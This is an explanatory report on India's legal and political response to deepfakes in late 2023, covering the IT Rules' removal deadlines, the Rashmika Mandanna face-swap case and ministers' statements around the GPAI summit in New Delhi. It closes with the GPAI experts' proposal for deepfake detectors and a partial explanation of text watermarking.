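# Deepfakes and misinformation in India's agenda for the 2023 GPAI summit in New Delhi

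## India's position on AI and online harm before November 2023

Indian leaders had been raising online harm with other governments, and had already mentioned deepfakes, before a faked video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna spread across social media in November 2023. Deccan Herald's *Deepfakes can create bigger crisis, warns PM Modi* (2023) reports that on 17 November Prime Minister Narendra Modi told reporters that people in villages and small towns have no way to check what they see online. On 12–14 December India hosted the annual summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in New Delhi, where ministers of the member countries adopted a declaration on AI. Although the summit came soon after the video, what India said there may not have been only a response to it.

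### Deepfakes and face swaps

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. The name combines "deep learning", the training of neural networks with many layers, and "fake". The Quint reported that the Mandanna video was a face swap that put her face on the body of Zara Patel, a British social media influencer.

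In the classic method, the maker of a deepfake collects hundreds or thousands of images of each of two faces and trains a neural network on them. One part of the network, the encoder, learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers that capture pose, expression and lighting. Two decoders, one for each person, learn to reconstruct that person's face from these numbers. The maker then runs each frame of the original video through the encoder and the other person's decoder, which produces the second person's face with the first person's expression and head angle. Software blends this face into the frame. Newer tools need far less work from the user, often just a single photograph, because their developers have already trained them on very large collections of faces.

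### GPAI and India's place in it

GPAI began in June 2020 as a partnership of governments and AI experts. India was one of its fifteen founding members, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, France and the European Union, according to IAS Gyan's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a study page for civil service candidates. By October 2023 it had 29 members, 28 countries and the EU, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023). China was not a member.

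Expert groups do most of GPAI's work, writing reports and building datasets and tools. Ministers meet once a year as the GPAI Council and may issue public statements or recommendations that draw on the experts' work. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which the Council approved in Tokyo in November 2022, membership carries no "legally binding rights or obligations under domestic or international law". A GPAI declaration can therefore record what governments agree on and influence what the experts study next, but it places no duty on social media companies. A host also cannot add its concerns to the text on its own, because any member may object and a decision then needs a two-thirds majority.

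The terms also focus GPAI's work on helping members apply AI and put into practice the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". Even so, ministers have repeatedly adopted declarations at their meetings. *GPAI Declarations* lists two from New Delhi, one from December 2023 and another from July 2024.

Three members lead the Council at any time, as incoming, lead and outgoing chair, in staggered one-year terms. The lead chair hosts the summit unless members agree otherwise. Japan hosted in Tokyo in November 2022 and was lead chair for the following year, with France outgoing and India incoming. India was next in line, so it hosted the December 2023 summit in New Delhi. Indian statements of the period were imprecise about these roles. In November 2022 an Indian ministry wrote that India was assuming "the Chair",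 and a year later an Indian minister still referred to his country as "the chair", although Japan was lead chair throughout. The incoming chair does have the power to propose themes for the experts' next year of work. The proposal goes to officials from all the member governments and then to the ministers for approval.

### Safe harbour and the IT Rules in late 2023

Indian platforms were subject to Indian law regardless of what GPAI's members agreed, and that law already covered much of what people later asked the government to do about deepfakes. It applies to intermediaries, which PRS Legislative Research's *Amendments to IT Rules, 2021* defines as entities that store or transmit data on behalf of others, including telecom and internet providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social media sites.

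Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 gives intermediaries a safe harbour from liability for third-party information. According to the text published by UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, an intermediary must either only provide access to a communication system, or refrain from initiating the transmission, choosing its receiver, or selecting or modifying its contents. It must also observe "due diligence" and follow the government's guidelines. It loses the protection if it helps bring about the unlawful act, or if it fails to remove unlawful material quickly after it learns of the material or the government notifies it.

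The Ministry of Electronics and IT (MeitY) sets out due diligence requirements in its *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), known as the IT Rules. Its last amendment before the deepfake affair was made on 6 April 2023, and that version was still in force at the end of the year, according to a legal note on Mondaq. Under Rule 7, an intermediary that fails to observe the rules loses the safe harbour in section 79(1) and becomes liable to punishment under any applicable law. This removes the platform's main defence, but a prosecutor or claimant would still have to show that some other law makes the platform responsible for what a user posted.

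Rule 3(1)(b) lists the content that platforms have to keep off their services. MeitY had strengthened this duty twice before the Mandanna video appeared. Under the original rules of February 2021, a platform only had to tell users, in its terms of service, what they must not post. From October 2022, it had to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting it. In April 2023, MeitY added the words "by itself", so the platform also had to make reasonable efforts not to host such content itself.

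Two items on the list matter for deepfakes. Clause (v) covers content that misleads people about the origin of a message, or that "knowingly and intentionally communicates any misinformation" or information that is patently false or misleading. The October 2022 amendment added the word "misinformation" to this clause. In April 2023 MeitY extended the clause to anything about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit identifies as fake, false or misleading. Clause (vi) covers content that "impersonates another person" and does not mention intent. A version of it had been in the rules from the start.

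The rules also set deadlines for removal, but press accounts from November 2023 are unreliable on them. The Quint reported that MeitY had told platforms to take deepfakes down within 24 hours, while LatestLY's *Govt Asks Social Media Firms to Identify, Remove Misinformation, Deepfakes* gave both 24 and 36 hours. Both figures come from the rules but apply to different procedures. The rules also include a 72-hour limit, which the coverage tended to omit.

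| What starts the clock | Content | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complaint by the person shown, or by someone on their behalf | Nudity, sexual acts, or electronic impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 3(2)(b) |
| A court order, or a notice from the government or its authorised agency | Information that any law in force prohibits | 36 hours | 3(1)(d) |
| A complaint by a user or victim to the platform's grievance officer | Most of the Rule 3(1)(b) list, including misinformation and impersonation | 72 hours | 3(2)(a) |

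Rule 3(2)(b) fits a case like Mandanna's most closely. It applies to "impersonation in an electronic form, including artificially morphed images of such individual", and MeitY had not changed it since 2021. Within 24 hours of the complaint, the platform must take "all reasonable and practicable measures" to remove the content or disable access to it. If it does not, the complainant may appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, whose members the government appoints. But the 24-hour deadline applies only if the victim, or someone acting for the victim, finds the fake and complains. On the wording of the rules, a stranger who reports a faked speech by a politician would trigger only the 72-hour limit. The 36-hour limit starts when the platform receives the court order or official notice, regardless of any user complaint.

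No provision required platforms to label AI-generated content or search for deepfakes. The closest was Rule 4(4), which required social media services with more than five million registered users in India to "endeavour" to use automated tools to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and exact copies of material they had already removed after a court order or government notice. Rule 4(4) would not cover a new face swap of an adult in an ordinary setting. The rules did require labels on some other content, such as posts that a large platform was paid to promote and content that it owned or exclusively controlled.

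Officials most often cited section 66D of the IT Act as the provision against people who make deepfakes, as opposed to the services that carry them. It punishes anyone who "cheats by personating" using a communication device or computer resource, with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to one lakh (100,000) rupees. *Sections Related to Cyber Crime* (2025), the Ministry of Electronics and IT's answer to a question in Parliament, gives the full text and a provision that makes offences carrying three years bailable. The word "cheats" narrows the offence. A swindler who uses a cloned voice to get money from a victim's relatives plainly commits it. Someone who puts an actress's face on another woman's body and posts the clip for attention may have harmed her badly, but it is harder to say whom he cheated. Other sections of the Act, on identity theft or obscene material, might cover some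 of these cases.

### "User harm" from Tokyo to Bletchley Park

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for electronics and IT, usually spoke for India on AI abroad. He spoke by video to GPAI's 2022 summit, held in Tokyo on 21–22 November, just over a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He told the other members that user harm and crime were proliferating online, and encouraged them to think about "a common framework of rules and guidelines about data governance, safety and trust". According to ThePrint's *India calls on global AI group members to come up with framework*, the framework was to concern the internet as much as AI. The Machinist reported his promise that India would work with other members on "adequate guardrails to prevent misuse and user harm".

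Chandrasekhar asked GPAI for a common framework of rules, which its terms of reference, approved at the same meeting, largely ruled out. Such a framework is much closer to "norms or policy" than to an applied project. He also treated AI as another instance of a problem that India already had with social media, and he still took this approach a year later. He did not mention deepfakes or generated content in the reported remarks.

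MeitY's April 2023 amendment defined "user harm" as "any effect which is detrimental to a user or child", which could cover almost anything. In the rules for intermediaries, though, the phrase appears only in provisions on online games. Chandrasekhar used it far more widely, for any harm that platforms and AI systems might do to their users.

That same month MeitY said it was not considering a law to regulate AI, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit 2023* (2023), notes from a coaching institute for civil service exams. The notes cite Chandrasekhar's speech in Britain that November as confirmation, at the highest level, that India had moved away from this position. The tone did change somewhat, but calling this a shift in position overstates it. India had asked for common rules in Tokyo five months before the April statement, and MeitY was tightening platforms'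 duties in the same month that it declined to legislate on AI. A government can oppose a law on AI development while wanting stricter rules for the services that spread AI output, and that seems to have been India's view all along.

Modi had raised the issue of deepfakes by early September 2023, days before New Delhi hosted the G20 summit of large economies. In a news agency interview, officially transcribed as PMIndia's *PTI's Exclusive Interview with Prime Minister Narendra Modi*, he warned that deepfakes could cause chaos and make news sources lose credibility, and that together with fake news they could feed social unrest. He added that India had made this a priority and had held a G20 conference on crime and security that dealt with AI. His November warnings were much more prominent. In September, the subject took up a few sentences of a long answer about cybercrime, money laundering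 and terrorism, and he proposed international cooperation on cyber security in general, with no measure aimed at deepfakes.

The last statements before the Mandanna video came from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023, which the British government had called mainly to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI. At the opening plenary, Chandrasekhar argued that governments had learned over 10 to 15 years that "by allowing innovation to get ahead of regulation" they exposed themselves to the toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation now found on social media, and that they should not repeat the mistake with AI. He wanted greater accountability for harm to users from AI and the wider internet. ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) quotes the speech at some length, but the quotations do not include the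 word "deepfake". It also lists disinformation and electoral security among the risks he was due to address the next day.

Accounts differ on whether Chandrasekhar mentioned deepfakes at Bletchley. OpenGov Asia (2023) mentions the harm from deepfakes without quotation marks, so the remark could be the reporter's own. IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal, has no such passage. India Education Diary's *India Asserts Strong Commitment to AI Safety and Accountability* (2023) is a longer version of the same text, apparently the ministry's full press release, and it quotes him directly. With more than 800 million Indians online, he said, "we have witnessed the very real harms caused by deep fakes and disinformation", and the conversation was "no longer purely academic". The quotation follows an account of his meeting on 1 November with Dara Calleary, an Irish junior minister. A press office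 may well have polished the wording, but the ministry was attributing a concern about deepfakes to its minister before the video made the subject unavoidable.

He gave it one sentence, though, in connection with a bilateral meeting, and the other remarks in the release concern user harm and platform accountability in general. He proposed an "institutional framework between countries" to the Dutch minister for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, which would define guardrails for platforms. He and his British counterpart, Viscount Camrose, discussed user harm from AI and agreed to work together on it in the coming months. He also invited all the countries present to the GPAI summit in New Delhi that December. He does not ask for watermarks, labels on AI-generated content or a new rule on deepfakes in any of the reports from Bletchley.

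## The viral video, the first advisory and Modi's warnings, November 2023

### The Mandanna case

The faked video of Rashmika Mandanna had been on Instagram for about three weeks before it became news. Zara Patel posted the original, a short clip of herself stepping into a lift in a black outfit, on 9 October 2023. On 13 October a Mandanna fan page posted a version with the actress's face, which drew more than 8.2 million views, according to the Indian fact-checking site Alt News. A fan page on Facebook got another 4.6 million. The Quint's *Rashmika Mandanna Deepfake Row* dates the Instagram post to 18 October but gives the same view count, so it is probably the same post. Delhi Police also gave the date as 13 October.

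The outcry began on 5 November, when a fact-check on X traced the clip to Patel. The fake is visibly flawed in its first frames, where Patel's face appears for a split second as she enters the lift and then changes into Mandanna's. The actor Amitabh Bachchan called for legal action the same day. On 6 November Mandanna wrote that she found the video "extremely scary", and that she could not imagine how she would have coped if it had happened to her at school or college. Patel said she had no part in making the video. She told The Quint that she had reported it to Instagram, and that people were now reporting her account.

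The Delhi Commission for Women complained to the police, who opened a case on 10 November. ThePrint's *Andhra engineer held for viral Rashmika Mandanna deepfake* lists charges under two forgery provisions of the Indian Penal Code and sections 66C and 66E of the IT Act, on identity theft and violation of privacy. It does not list section 66D, on cheating by personation, which officials had been citing. Its absence supports the doubt about whether someone who posts a face swap for attention has "cheated" anybody.

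Accounts of the case differ on the number of arrests, but the police arrested only one person. On 20 December they announced that they had traced four suspects, who turned out to have uploaded the video but not made it, according to Outlook India's *Rashmika Mandanna Deepfake Video*. The headline of Madhyamam's *Delhi Police nabs 4 suspects in Rashmika Mandanna Deepfake video case* implies four arrests, but the text reports only that the police tracked the four down. The arrest came a month later. Udayavani's *Wanted to increase followers* (2024), a news agency report of 20 January, describes the arrested man as an engineering graduate from Guntur, in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, who ran the fan page.

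Police said he had confessed and had wanted more followers. The page grew from about 90,000 to 108,000 followers in two weeks, according to The News Minute's *Andhra techie made Rashmika Mandanna's deepfake for followers on fan page*. After the outcry he deleted the post and renamed the page, and police examined more than 500 accounts before they found him. His page was one of many. The Quint found at least six more face swaps on his page, one of them made by a linked page whose operator offered a face-swap tutorial for about 1,000 rupees. The operator told The Quint that the aim was to make money, but that the tutorial had earned nothing because free ones were widely available on YouTube.

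Faked clips of the actresses Katrina Kaif and Kajol and doctored clips from the Madhya Pradesh election campaign also circulated that month. In one campaign clip, the former chief minister Kamal Nath seemed to promise to cancel a popular welfare scheme.

### The advisory of 7 November

Chandrasekhar responded on X on 6 November, and the next day MeitY sent an advisory to the large social media platforms. An advisory tells platforms how to meet duties they already have and cannot create new ones. Odisha News Times' *Union Government issues advisory to social media intermediaries to identify misinformation* (2023) reprints the public statement, in which MeitY told the platforms to:

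- make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes, especially content that breaks the rules or the platform's own user agreement;
- act on such cases well within the time limits of the IT Rules;
- cause users not to host such content;
- remove it within 36 hours of a report;
- disable access to it, again within the time limits.

MeitY added a reminder that platforms which failed to comply could lose their safe harbour under Rule 7.

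Most of this restated the rules, though the first point went slightly beyond them, since they did not oblige platforms to look for deepfakes. Chandrasekhar called the letter the second advisory "within the last six months". The only earlier one mentioned in Inc42's *Rashmika Mandanna's Fake Video* dates from February 2023, nine months before, so either MeitY had sent another in between or the minister was being imprecise. In February, MeitY had also asked platforms to remove deepfake images within 24 hours of a complaint.

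The press reported deadlines of both 24 and 36 hours in November because MeitY issued two texts on the same day. The first was the letter, which an official described to a news agency. Udayavani's *Govt issues advisory to social media companies on Rashmika Mandanna deep fake* (2023) carries that account, and its 24-hour deadline comes from Rule 3(2)(b), on complaints about impersonation and morphed images. According to Reetu's *Govt. issued advisory to social sites to identify misinformation and deepfakes* (2023), the public statement followed within hours and gave a 36-hour deadline.

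The 36-hour figure matches what Chandrasekhar had written on X the day before. NDTV's *3 Years Jail, 1 Lakh Fine* quotes him as saying that platforms had to remove misinformation in 36 hours "when reported by any user or govt". The reporters who wrote "36 hours" had therefore quoted the minister correctly, but he had the rule wrong, since a user's complaint normally starts the 72-hour limit rather than the 36-hour one. The confusion continued at a meeting with platforms on 24 November, where he gave the limit as 36 hours according to one outlet and 24 according to another.

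The letter reminded platforms of the weakest version of MeitY's impersonation rule. According to the news agency's summary, platforms had to "inform users not to host any content that impersonates another person". That was the 2021 duty, which MeitY had since strengthened twice. *Protection Against Deepfake Video Crimes* (2023), the Ministry of Electronics and IT's answer to Parliament of 8 December, repeats the old wording and cites the impersonation clause by the number it had before the 2022 amendment.

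### The Mandanna clip under the rules

The clip clearly fell under clause (vi) of Rule 3(1)(b), on impersonation. Clause (v) applied less clearly, because it covers only misinformation that is spread knowingly. The man who ran the fan page knew the video was fake, but many of the people who shared it probably did not.

From 13 October, Instagram had to make reasonable efforts not to host the clip. The rules set no deadline for this and do not define what counts as a reasonable effort against a fake that nobody has flagged yet.

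Platforms faced a deadline only after a complaint, and for the 24-hour limit in Rule 3(2)(b) the complaint had to come from Mandanna or someone acting for her. Her public post on X on 6 November would not have started the 24-hour period for Instagram or Facebook. If her manager had complained to Instagram at noon that day, Instagram would have had until noon on 7 November to take reasonable measures to remove the clip. Facebook and X would each have needed a separate complaint. Since the complaint form asks for details of the content or its link, she would probably also have had to list the copies, which Alt News found on several pages across all three services.

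Patel's position is less clear. The rule covers "artificially morphed images of such individual", and the body in the video is hers, so the wording could include her. But in its December answer MeitY described the complainant as "the impersonated individual" or someone that person has authorised, which means Mandanna. On that reading, a report from Patel to Instagram would have started only the 72-hour limit, as would one from a fan or a fact-checker.

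The advisory probably did not count as the official notice that starts the 36-hour limit, because MeitY was writing to all the large platforms about deepfakes in general, not about particular items. Police were still asking Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, for the clip's web address on 11 November, according to press reports collected in OECD's *Delhi Police Investigates Viral Rashmika Mandanna Deepfake Video Incident*.

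NDTV noted on 7 November that the video was still on social media, but this does not show that any platform had missed a deadline. Quite possibly no deadline applied for most of the time the clip was spreading, because the woman entitled to the fastest removal had not yet complained.

### Modi and the garba video

Modi spoke about deepfakes on 17 November, at a Diwali gathering for journalists at the headquarters of his party, the BJP. He told them that a very large part of society has no "parallel verification system", and that people tend to trust whatever looks like media, just as they respect anyone dressed in saffron, the colour of Hindu holy men. Daily Excelsior's *Modi says deepfakes can trigger big crisis* quotes him as saying that deepfakes could therefore "stoke the fire of discontent" in a country as diverse as India. He asked the journalists to help educate the public.

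Modi also said he had told the ChatGPT team at their last meeting that deepfakes should carry a notice, like the health warnings on cigarettes and tobacco, so that people would know they were not real. Aditi Tandon of The Tribune reported that he was revealing this request for the first time. Labels had not come up in the reports of what India said at Bletchley two weeks earlier, so the request added to its public position. Such a notice would have done little about the Mandanna video, because ChatGPT did not make face-swap videos and a man who wanted followers for his fan page had no reason to use a tool that marked his work as fake.

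Modi mentioned a video of himself dancing the garba, a Gujarati folk dance, to show how convincing deepfakes had become. He said he had not danced it since his schooldays, yet even people who loved him were forwarding the video. "I have been a victim of a deep fake video," he said, as quoted in *PM doppelganger says it's him in garba clip* (Naik, 2023).

The video was real footage of another man. Eight days earlier, on 9 November, Hazel Gandhi had identified the dancer for the fact-checking site BOOM as Vikas Mahante, an actor who attends events as Modi's double (*Video of Narendra Modi Lookalike Viral As PM Doing Garba*, 2023). She matched the background and the guests' clothes to a video on Mahante's Instagram page, found an invitation giving the venue as a leisure centre in Harrow, London, and confirmed it with Mahante. Alt News reached the same conclusion using similar methods. After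 the prime minister's remarks, Mahante repeated publicly that he was the dancer and added that he "in no way" claimed to be Modi or impersonated him, according to OdishaBytes' *PM's Doppelganger Clarifies Viral Garba Video Was Not Deepfake, 'It Was Him'*.

Modi's mistake supports his point about verification better than his example did. The correct answer had been public for more than a week, and several commenters under the viral posts had guessed it, but it had not reached Modi or whoever briefed him. The Quint's fact-check also made a mistake at first, placing the dance at a festival in Mumbai before correcting this to London. A villager with a phone is much more likely to miss a published fact-check than a prime minister with a large staff.

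Watermarks and even a perfect deepfake detector would not have flagged the garba video, however, because no AI system had produced it. The falsehood was in the captions. Fact-checkers checked both the garba and Mandanna videos by finding where the footage came from, which works whether or not anyone used AI. A government that treats false video as an AI problem will tend to rely on labels and detectors, which miss a lookalike, an old clip with a new date or a misleading cut. The word "deepfake" can also do harm when people apply it to real footage. Modi seems to have made an honest error, but a politician caught on camera could deliberately make the same false claim.

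### Injury to a person and deception of the public

Chandrasekhar called deepfakes the "latest and even more dangerous and damaging form of misinformation". By February 2024 the two terms had become almost interchangeable. The Ministry of Electronics and IT (2024) wrote to Parliament about "misinformation which are nothing but deepfakes powered by AI". This usage conflates harm to the person in the video with deception of its viewers.

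A deepfake can harm the people in it even when viewers know it is fake. If the fan page had captioned its clip "made with AI", Mandanna's face would still have been on another woman's body, in a video that The News Minute describes as made to sexualise her without her consent, and Patel would still have lost control of her own image. Most victims of this kind are women. The Quint cites a 2019 study by the firm DeepTrace in which 96 per cent of deepfake videos were pornography, nearly all of it involving women. The figure is old, and cheap tools have since brought in many other uses, but Chandrasekhar also said in his statement of 7 November that deepfakes "harm women in particular".

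A video can deceive people without such a victim, as the garba video did when it misled thousands about a harmless dance, and Modi joked about it. The Kamal Nath clip did both kinds of damage because it attributed false statements to a politician and misinformed voters about a benefit they might lose.

The remedies therefore differ. The person shown needs her consent respected and the video removed quickly, and she is the natural one to request removal. Labels and fact-checks help the public but do not undo the harm to her. Removing content to prevent deception is riskier because somebody has to decide what is true. For claims about the central government, the April 2023 rules gave that decision to a government unit.

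Joining impersonation and misinformation was practical because they are neighbouring clauses in the same list, so MeitY could press platforms on both with one letter. But it put the people shown in deepfakes at a disadvantage. A woman who read the minister's statement on 7 November would have been told that platforms had 36 hours to act on her report, when the rule written for her case gave them 24.

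Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister and Chandrasekhar's senior, came closer to distinguishing deepfakes from misinformation on 23 November, when a reporter asked him how they differed. He replied that using AI to improve a photograph was harmless, while making a video with somebody else's face could be "totally wrong". But he then moved from the use of a person's face to the deception of voters, giving as his example a clip in which the chief minister of Madhya Pradesh seemed to tell people they could vote for the opposition. He called that "deep misinformation".

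### Modi's G20 remarks of 22 November

On 22 November Modi chaired a virtual summit of the G20 leaders and connected deepfakes with the coming GPAI meeting. According to the official text on PMIndia, he spoke of growing concern about the negative use of AI and said India wanted countries to "work together on global regulation of A.I." He also spoke of how dangerous deepfakes are "for society, for the individual". He said that AI should reach the people and must be safe for society, and that "with this approach" India would host the GPAI summit the following month. He asked the other leaders to cooperate there as well.

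In September, Modi had mentioned deepfakes only in passing. In November, he called for global regulation in his remarks to the G20 and immediately afterward named deepfakes, the only danger of AI he mentioned. No other statement that month linked the deepfake affair so directly to the GPAI summit.

In this passage, the affair seems only to have given Modi an example he was willing to use. It did not bring about the summit, because India had been due to host GPAI since the previous year. The call for regulation was not new either, because Chandrasekhar had asked for common international rules in Tokyo in 2022. "This approach" most naturally refers to the sentence just before it, about AI that is safe and widely available, and that sentence could have opened any Indian speech on the subject. Modi was also pointing the leaders to GPAI, whose terms of reference steer it away from making rules.

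### The ministers' meetings of 23 and 24 November

The day after the G20 summit, Vaishnaw met social media companies, makers of AI tools, academics and the software industry association NASSCOM. According to the ministry's account in Governance Now's *Deepfake* (2023), they agreed to work on four "pillars": detecting deepfakes before and after users post them, preventing their spread, speeding up reporting and the handling of complaints, and running a public awareness campaign.

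Vaishnaw went well beyond this when he spoke to reporters. He called deepfakes a new threat to democracy and said drafting would start that day on a regulation, which could be an amendment, new rules or a new law (NewsDrum, *New regulation to tackle deepfakes soon; Vaishnaw meets social media platforms*). It would hold both the creator and the platform responsible and apply to anything circulating in India, wherever it was made. He said labels and watermarks were an absolute necessity but not enough. Asked whether a party could use AI to put its campaigner's speech into other languages, he did not say yes or no, only that users should have a right to know "what is natural and what is not natural" (Rizwan, 2023, *India's Plan To Tackle Deepfake*).

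Rizwan understood that draft regulations would appear within ten days, and Vaishnaw did speak of "regulations and actionable items" in that time. But in its written statement, the ministry promised only a list of action items within ten days. It gave no date for the regulation, on which it would first invite public comments.

On 24 November Chandrasekhar held his own meeting with the platforms. He said the companies had all agreed that the existing IT Rules already gave them adequate duties to deal with deepfakes. They had seven days to bring their terms of use into line with the rules' list of prohibited content. He said there were twelve kinds, although Rule 3(1)(b) listed eleven. From then on the government would act on every violation. He also told the companies that the government had been warning them about misinformation and deepfakes since October 2022, according to Storyboard18's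 *MeitY gives 7 day deadline to social media platforms* (2023). The Tribune's *Centre gives 7-day deadline to social media platforms to address deepfakes* added that the ministry would help victims file police complaints.

The two ministers did not contradict each other outright, since Chandrasekhar also said that a future law was "certainly required" because the IT Act was 23 years old. But if the existing rules were adequate, the case for an urgent new regulation on deepfakes was weaker than Vaishnaw had suggested, and companies that preferred familiar rules had good reason to agree with Chandrasekhar.

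Vaishnaw's ten days ended on 3 December. On 8 December, four days before the GPAI summit opened, Chandrasekhar replied in writing to Vandana Chavan, a member of the upper house. She had asked whether existing law was sufficient and whether the government planned stricter laws for users of deepfake technology and for intermediaries. He described the existing provisions and the advisories but did not mention a draft.

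## Deepfakes at the summit, 12–14 December 2023

On the day Chandrasekhar answered Parliament, Modi promoted the GPAI summit in a post on X that listed technology, innovation, healthcare, education and agriculture as fields in which AI "has a positive impact". He mentioned no risks in the post, which is reproduced in narendramodi.in's *PM writes a LinkedIn post on upcoming GPAI Summit* (2023).

MeitY's goals for the summit were similar. Abhishek Singh, a senior official there, said the week before that he hoped the members would adopt a declaration on access to computing power, secure and accessible datasets, unbiased algorithms, and ways to assess AI systems, though he did not list deepfakes. He also told ThePrint (*Global framework required to leverage the opportunities of AI*, 2023) that India looked at AI regulation from the "point of user harm", as it had since 2022.

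### Modi's opening speech

Modi opened the summit on 12 December with a speech that runs to about 1,500 words in the official English text on PMIndia. He gave deepfakes one sentence, more than halfway through: "The challenge of 'deepfake' is in front of the whole world today." It began a list that continued with cyber security, data theft and terrorists getting hold of AI tools. He expanded only on the last, warning that AI-equipped weapons in terrorists' hands would have a huge impact on global security. He did not mention the Mandanna video, the garba video or social media platforms.

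Most of the speech was about development. Modi described a chatbot that tells farmers about their payments, AI training in smaller cities, and a planned national AI mission to build computing capacity for start-ups. He said unequal access to technology had widened inequality in the last century, and that the Global South would accept AI if its countries had a real part in developing it. Near the end, he spent longer on Indian languages, Sanskrit and the missing volumes of Vedic mathematics than he had on deepfakes.

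He did make two requests about risk. He asked for a global framework for the ethical use of AI, as he had at the G20 in November. This time he wanted it finished "within a given time limit" and said it should include protocols for testing and deploying "high-risk or frontier AI tools". The Bletchley summit had used "frontier" to mean the most capable general-purpose models. Rules for testing those models would probably not cover a face-swap program like the one used to make the Mandanna clip, because such a program doesn't need a frontier model.

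He made his other request in a series of questions to the experts in the hall, asking whether they could introduce a "software watermark" to show that a piece of information or a product was AI-generated. He said people who use such information would then "be aware of its limitations". In November he had wanted a warning on deepfakes so that viewers would know they were not real, but here he seems to have been thinking mainly of AI output that might be wrong. The Hindu's report of the opening day connected the watermark with deepfakes, which is a fair guess given his earlier remarks, but he did not make the connection himself.

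### The programme

The official agenda (GPAI, 2023) lists 26 numbered side events, nine more run by GPAI's experts, and eight meetings of GPAI's own bodies. No entry contains the word "deepfake" or "misinformation". Only one mentions "disinformation". That session, "Generative AI: Issues & Challenges" on the last morning, was also to cover ethical deployment, privacy, data governance and bias. On the last afternoon, GPAI's experts held a related session on whether there was a way to "democratize harmful content moderation in social media". The government counted around 30 sessions in all, so about one in thirty was listed as covering false content.

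An agenda is weak evidence of what people discussed, and this one has obvious mistakes. The session on education and skills has the same description as one on turning AI into products, and most of the climate session's description appears under the session on the global AI divide. The experts' events have titles but no descriptions.

The government's closing report, written after the sessions, is much the same. As reprinted in India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023), it lists ten major outcomes and describes the sessions one by one, without mentioning deepfakes, misinformation or disinformation. Its account of the generative AI panel covers ethical development, healthcare, agriculture, India's many languages and the G7's principles. Speakers may well have raised deepfakes in passing, but the ministry had spent much of November on the subject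 and had little reason to leave it out if it had been prominent.

The remarks of Vaishnaw, the senior minister, are the most surprising, because he had called deepfakes a new threat to democracy less than three weeks before the summit. On 11 December he told reporters that the summit would discuss farming and healthcare thoroughly. The closing report's summary of his opening address covers services in local languages, personalised learning, AI-powered diagnosis and precision agriculture.

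### Chandrasekhar's announcement

Deepfakes made the news from the summit through an interview Chandrasekhar gave to Shouvik Das of Mint. He said the government had an advisory on deepfakes ready and would send it to technology companies after the summit, which Das (2023) reported in *'Advisory on deepfakes soon'* on 14 December, the closing day. afaqs!'s *IT Minister announces deepfake advisory for tech firms* (2023) quotes the interview at more length. Chandrasekhar said there was no separate regulation for deepfakes because Rule 3(1)(b)(v) of the IT Rules already covered them, and he now wanted "100% enforcement". He said platforms should already have brought their terms of use into line with the rules and taught users what they must not post, but had not done so. He added that if they also ignored the advisory, the government would amend the rules to make them "even tighter".

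This settled, for the time being, the two ministers' disagreement from November. Vaishnaw had said that drafting of a regulation would begin at once, but three weeks later the government offered another letter about existing duties and only threatened a new rule. Chandrasekhar also cited clause (v), on misinformation, although clause (vi), on impersonation, better fits a case like Mandanna's.

He said the advisory would go out "as soon as GPAI is done", but the reports give no reason for the wait. MeitY may have been busy, or it may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with companies such as Google and Microsoft while their staff were speaking on its panels. In either case, the government was handling deepfakes as a matter between itself and the platforms. MeitY issued the advisory on 26 December and did not need GPAI's other members to do so.

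Chandrasekhar warned against "demonising AI" at a different event, a media companies' conclave in Bengaluru. According to Storyboard18, he recalled telling the Bletchley summit that governments were overcorrecting and creating a narrative that demonised AI. In the Bengaluru speech he also said "we must move away from light touch regulation", although Singh had just told ThePrint that the world should combine innovation with "light-touch regulation". The two statements are compatible if Singh meant AI developers and Chandrasekhar meant social media platforms, which is roughly the position India had taken since April.

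### The experts' proposal: no release without a detector

Modi asked the experts about watermarks five months after some of them had published a much more demanding idea. *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi et al., July 2023) proposed that no organisation should release a new state-of-the-art generative model until it had demonstrated a reliable detector for the model's output. The detector would be free, and anyone could submit a text or image to learn whether the model had made all or part of it. The report came from GPAI's project on social media governance, led by Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa. The co-authors, who included the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wrote in a personal capacity, and the report states that it does not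 necessarily reflect the views of GPAI or its members.

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues revised the proposal in October. *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi et al., 2023) begins with a weakness in laws that require people to label the AI content they spread. Someone who wants to deceive will not add the label, so viewers need their own way to check whether content is AI-generated.

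Detectors that examine only the content will not stay reliable for long. They look for statistical differences between generated and human-made material, and these differences shrink as developers train generators to reproduce human patterns more closely. The July report cites OpenAI's tests on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Classifiers detected its output with around 95% accuracy on texts of about 200 words, but accuracy fell as low as 74% when the testers had customised the model for a particular subject. Later models write far more convincingly. A reliable detector therefore needs the generator to leave a hidden trace in its output or keep a record of it. Only the organisation that builds or runs the generator can arrange this, so the experts wanted the law to require that organisation to do so.

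#### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden trace. The experts cite a method for text by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which works roughly as follows. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, based on a probability for every possible next word. The watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into two seemingly random lists, "green" and "red". It then slightly raises the probabilities of the green words. The lists change at every step, so a reader sees nothing odd, but anyone with the key can reconstruct them and count the green words.

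If the lists are of equal size, about half the words in an ordinary text will be green by chance. For a text of *T* words with *G* green ones, the detector computes

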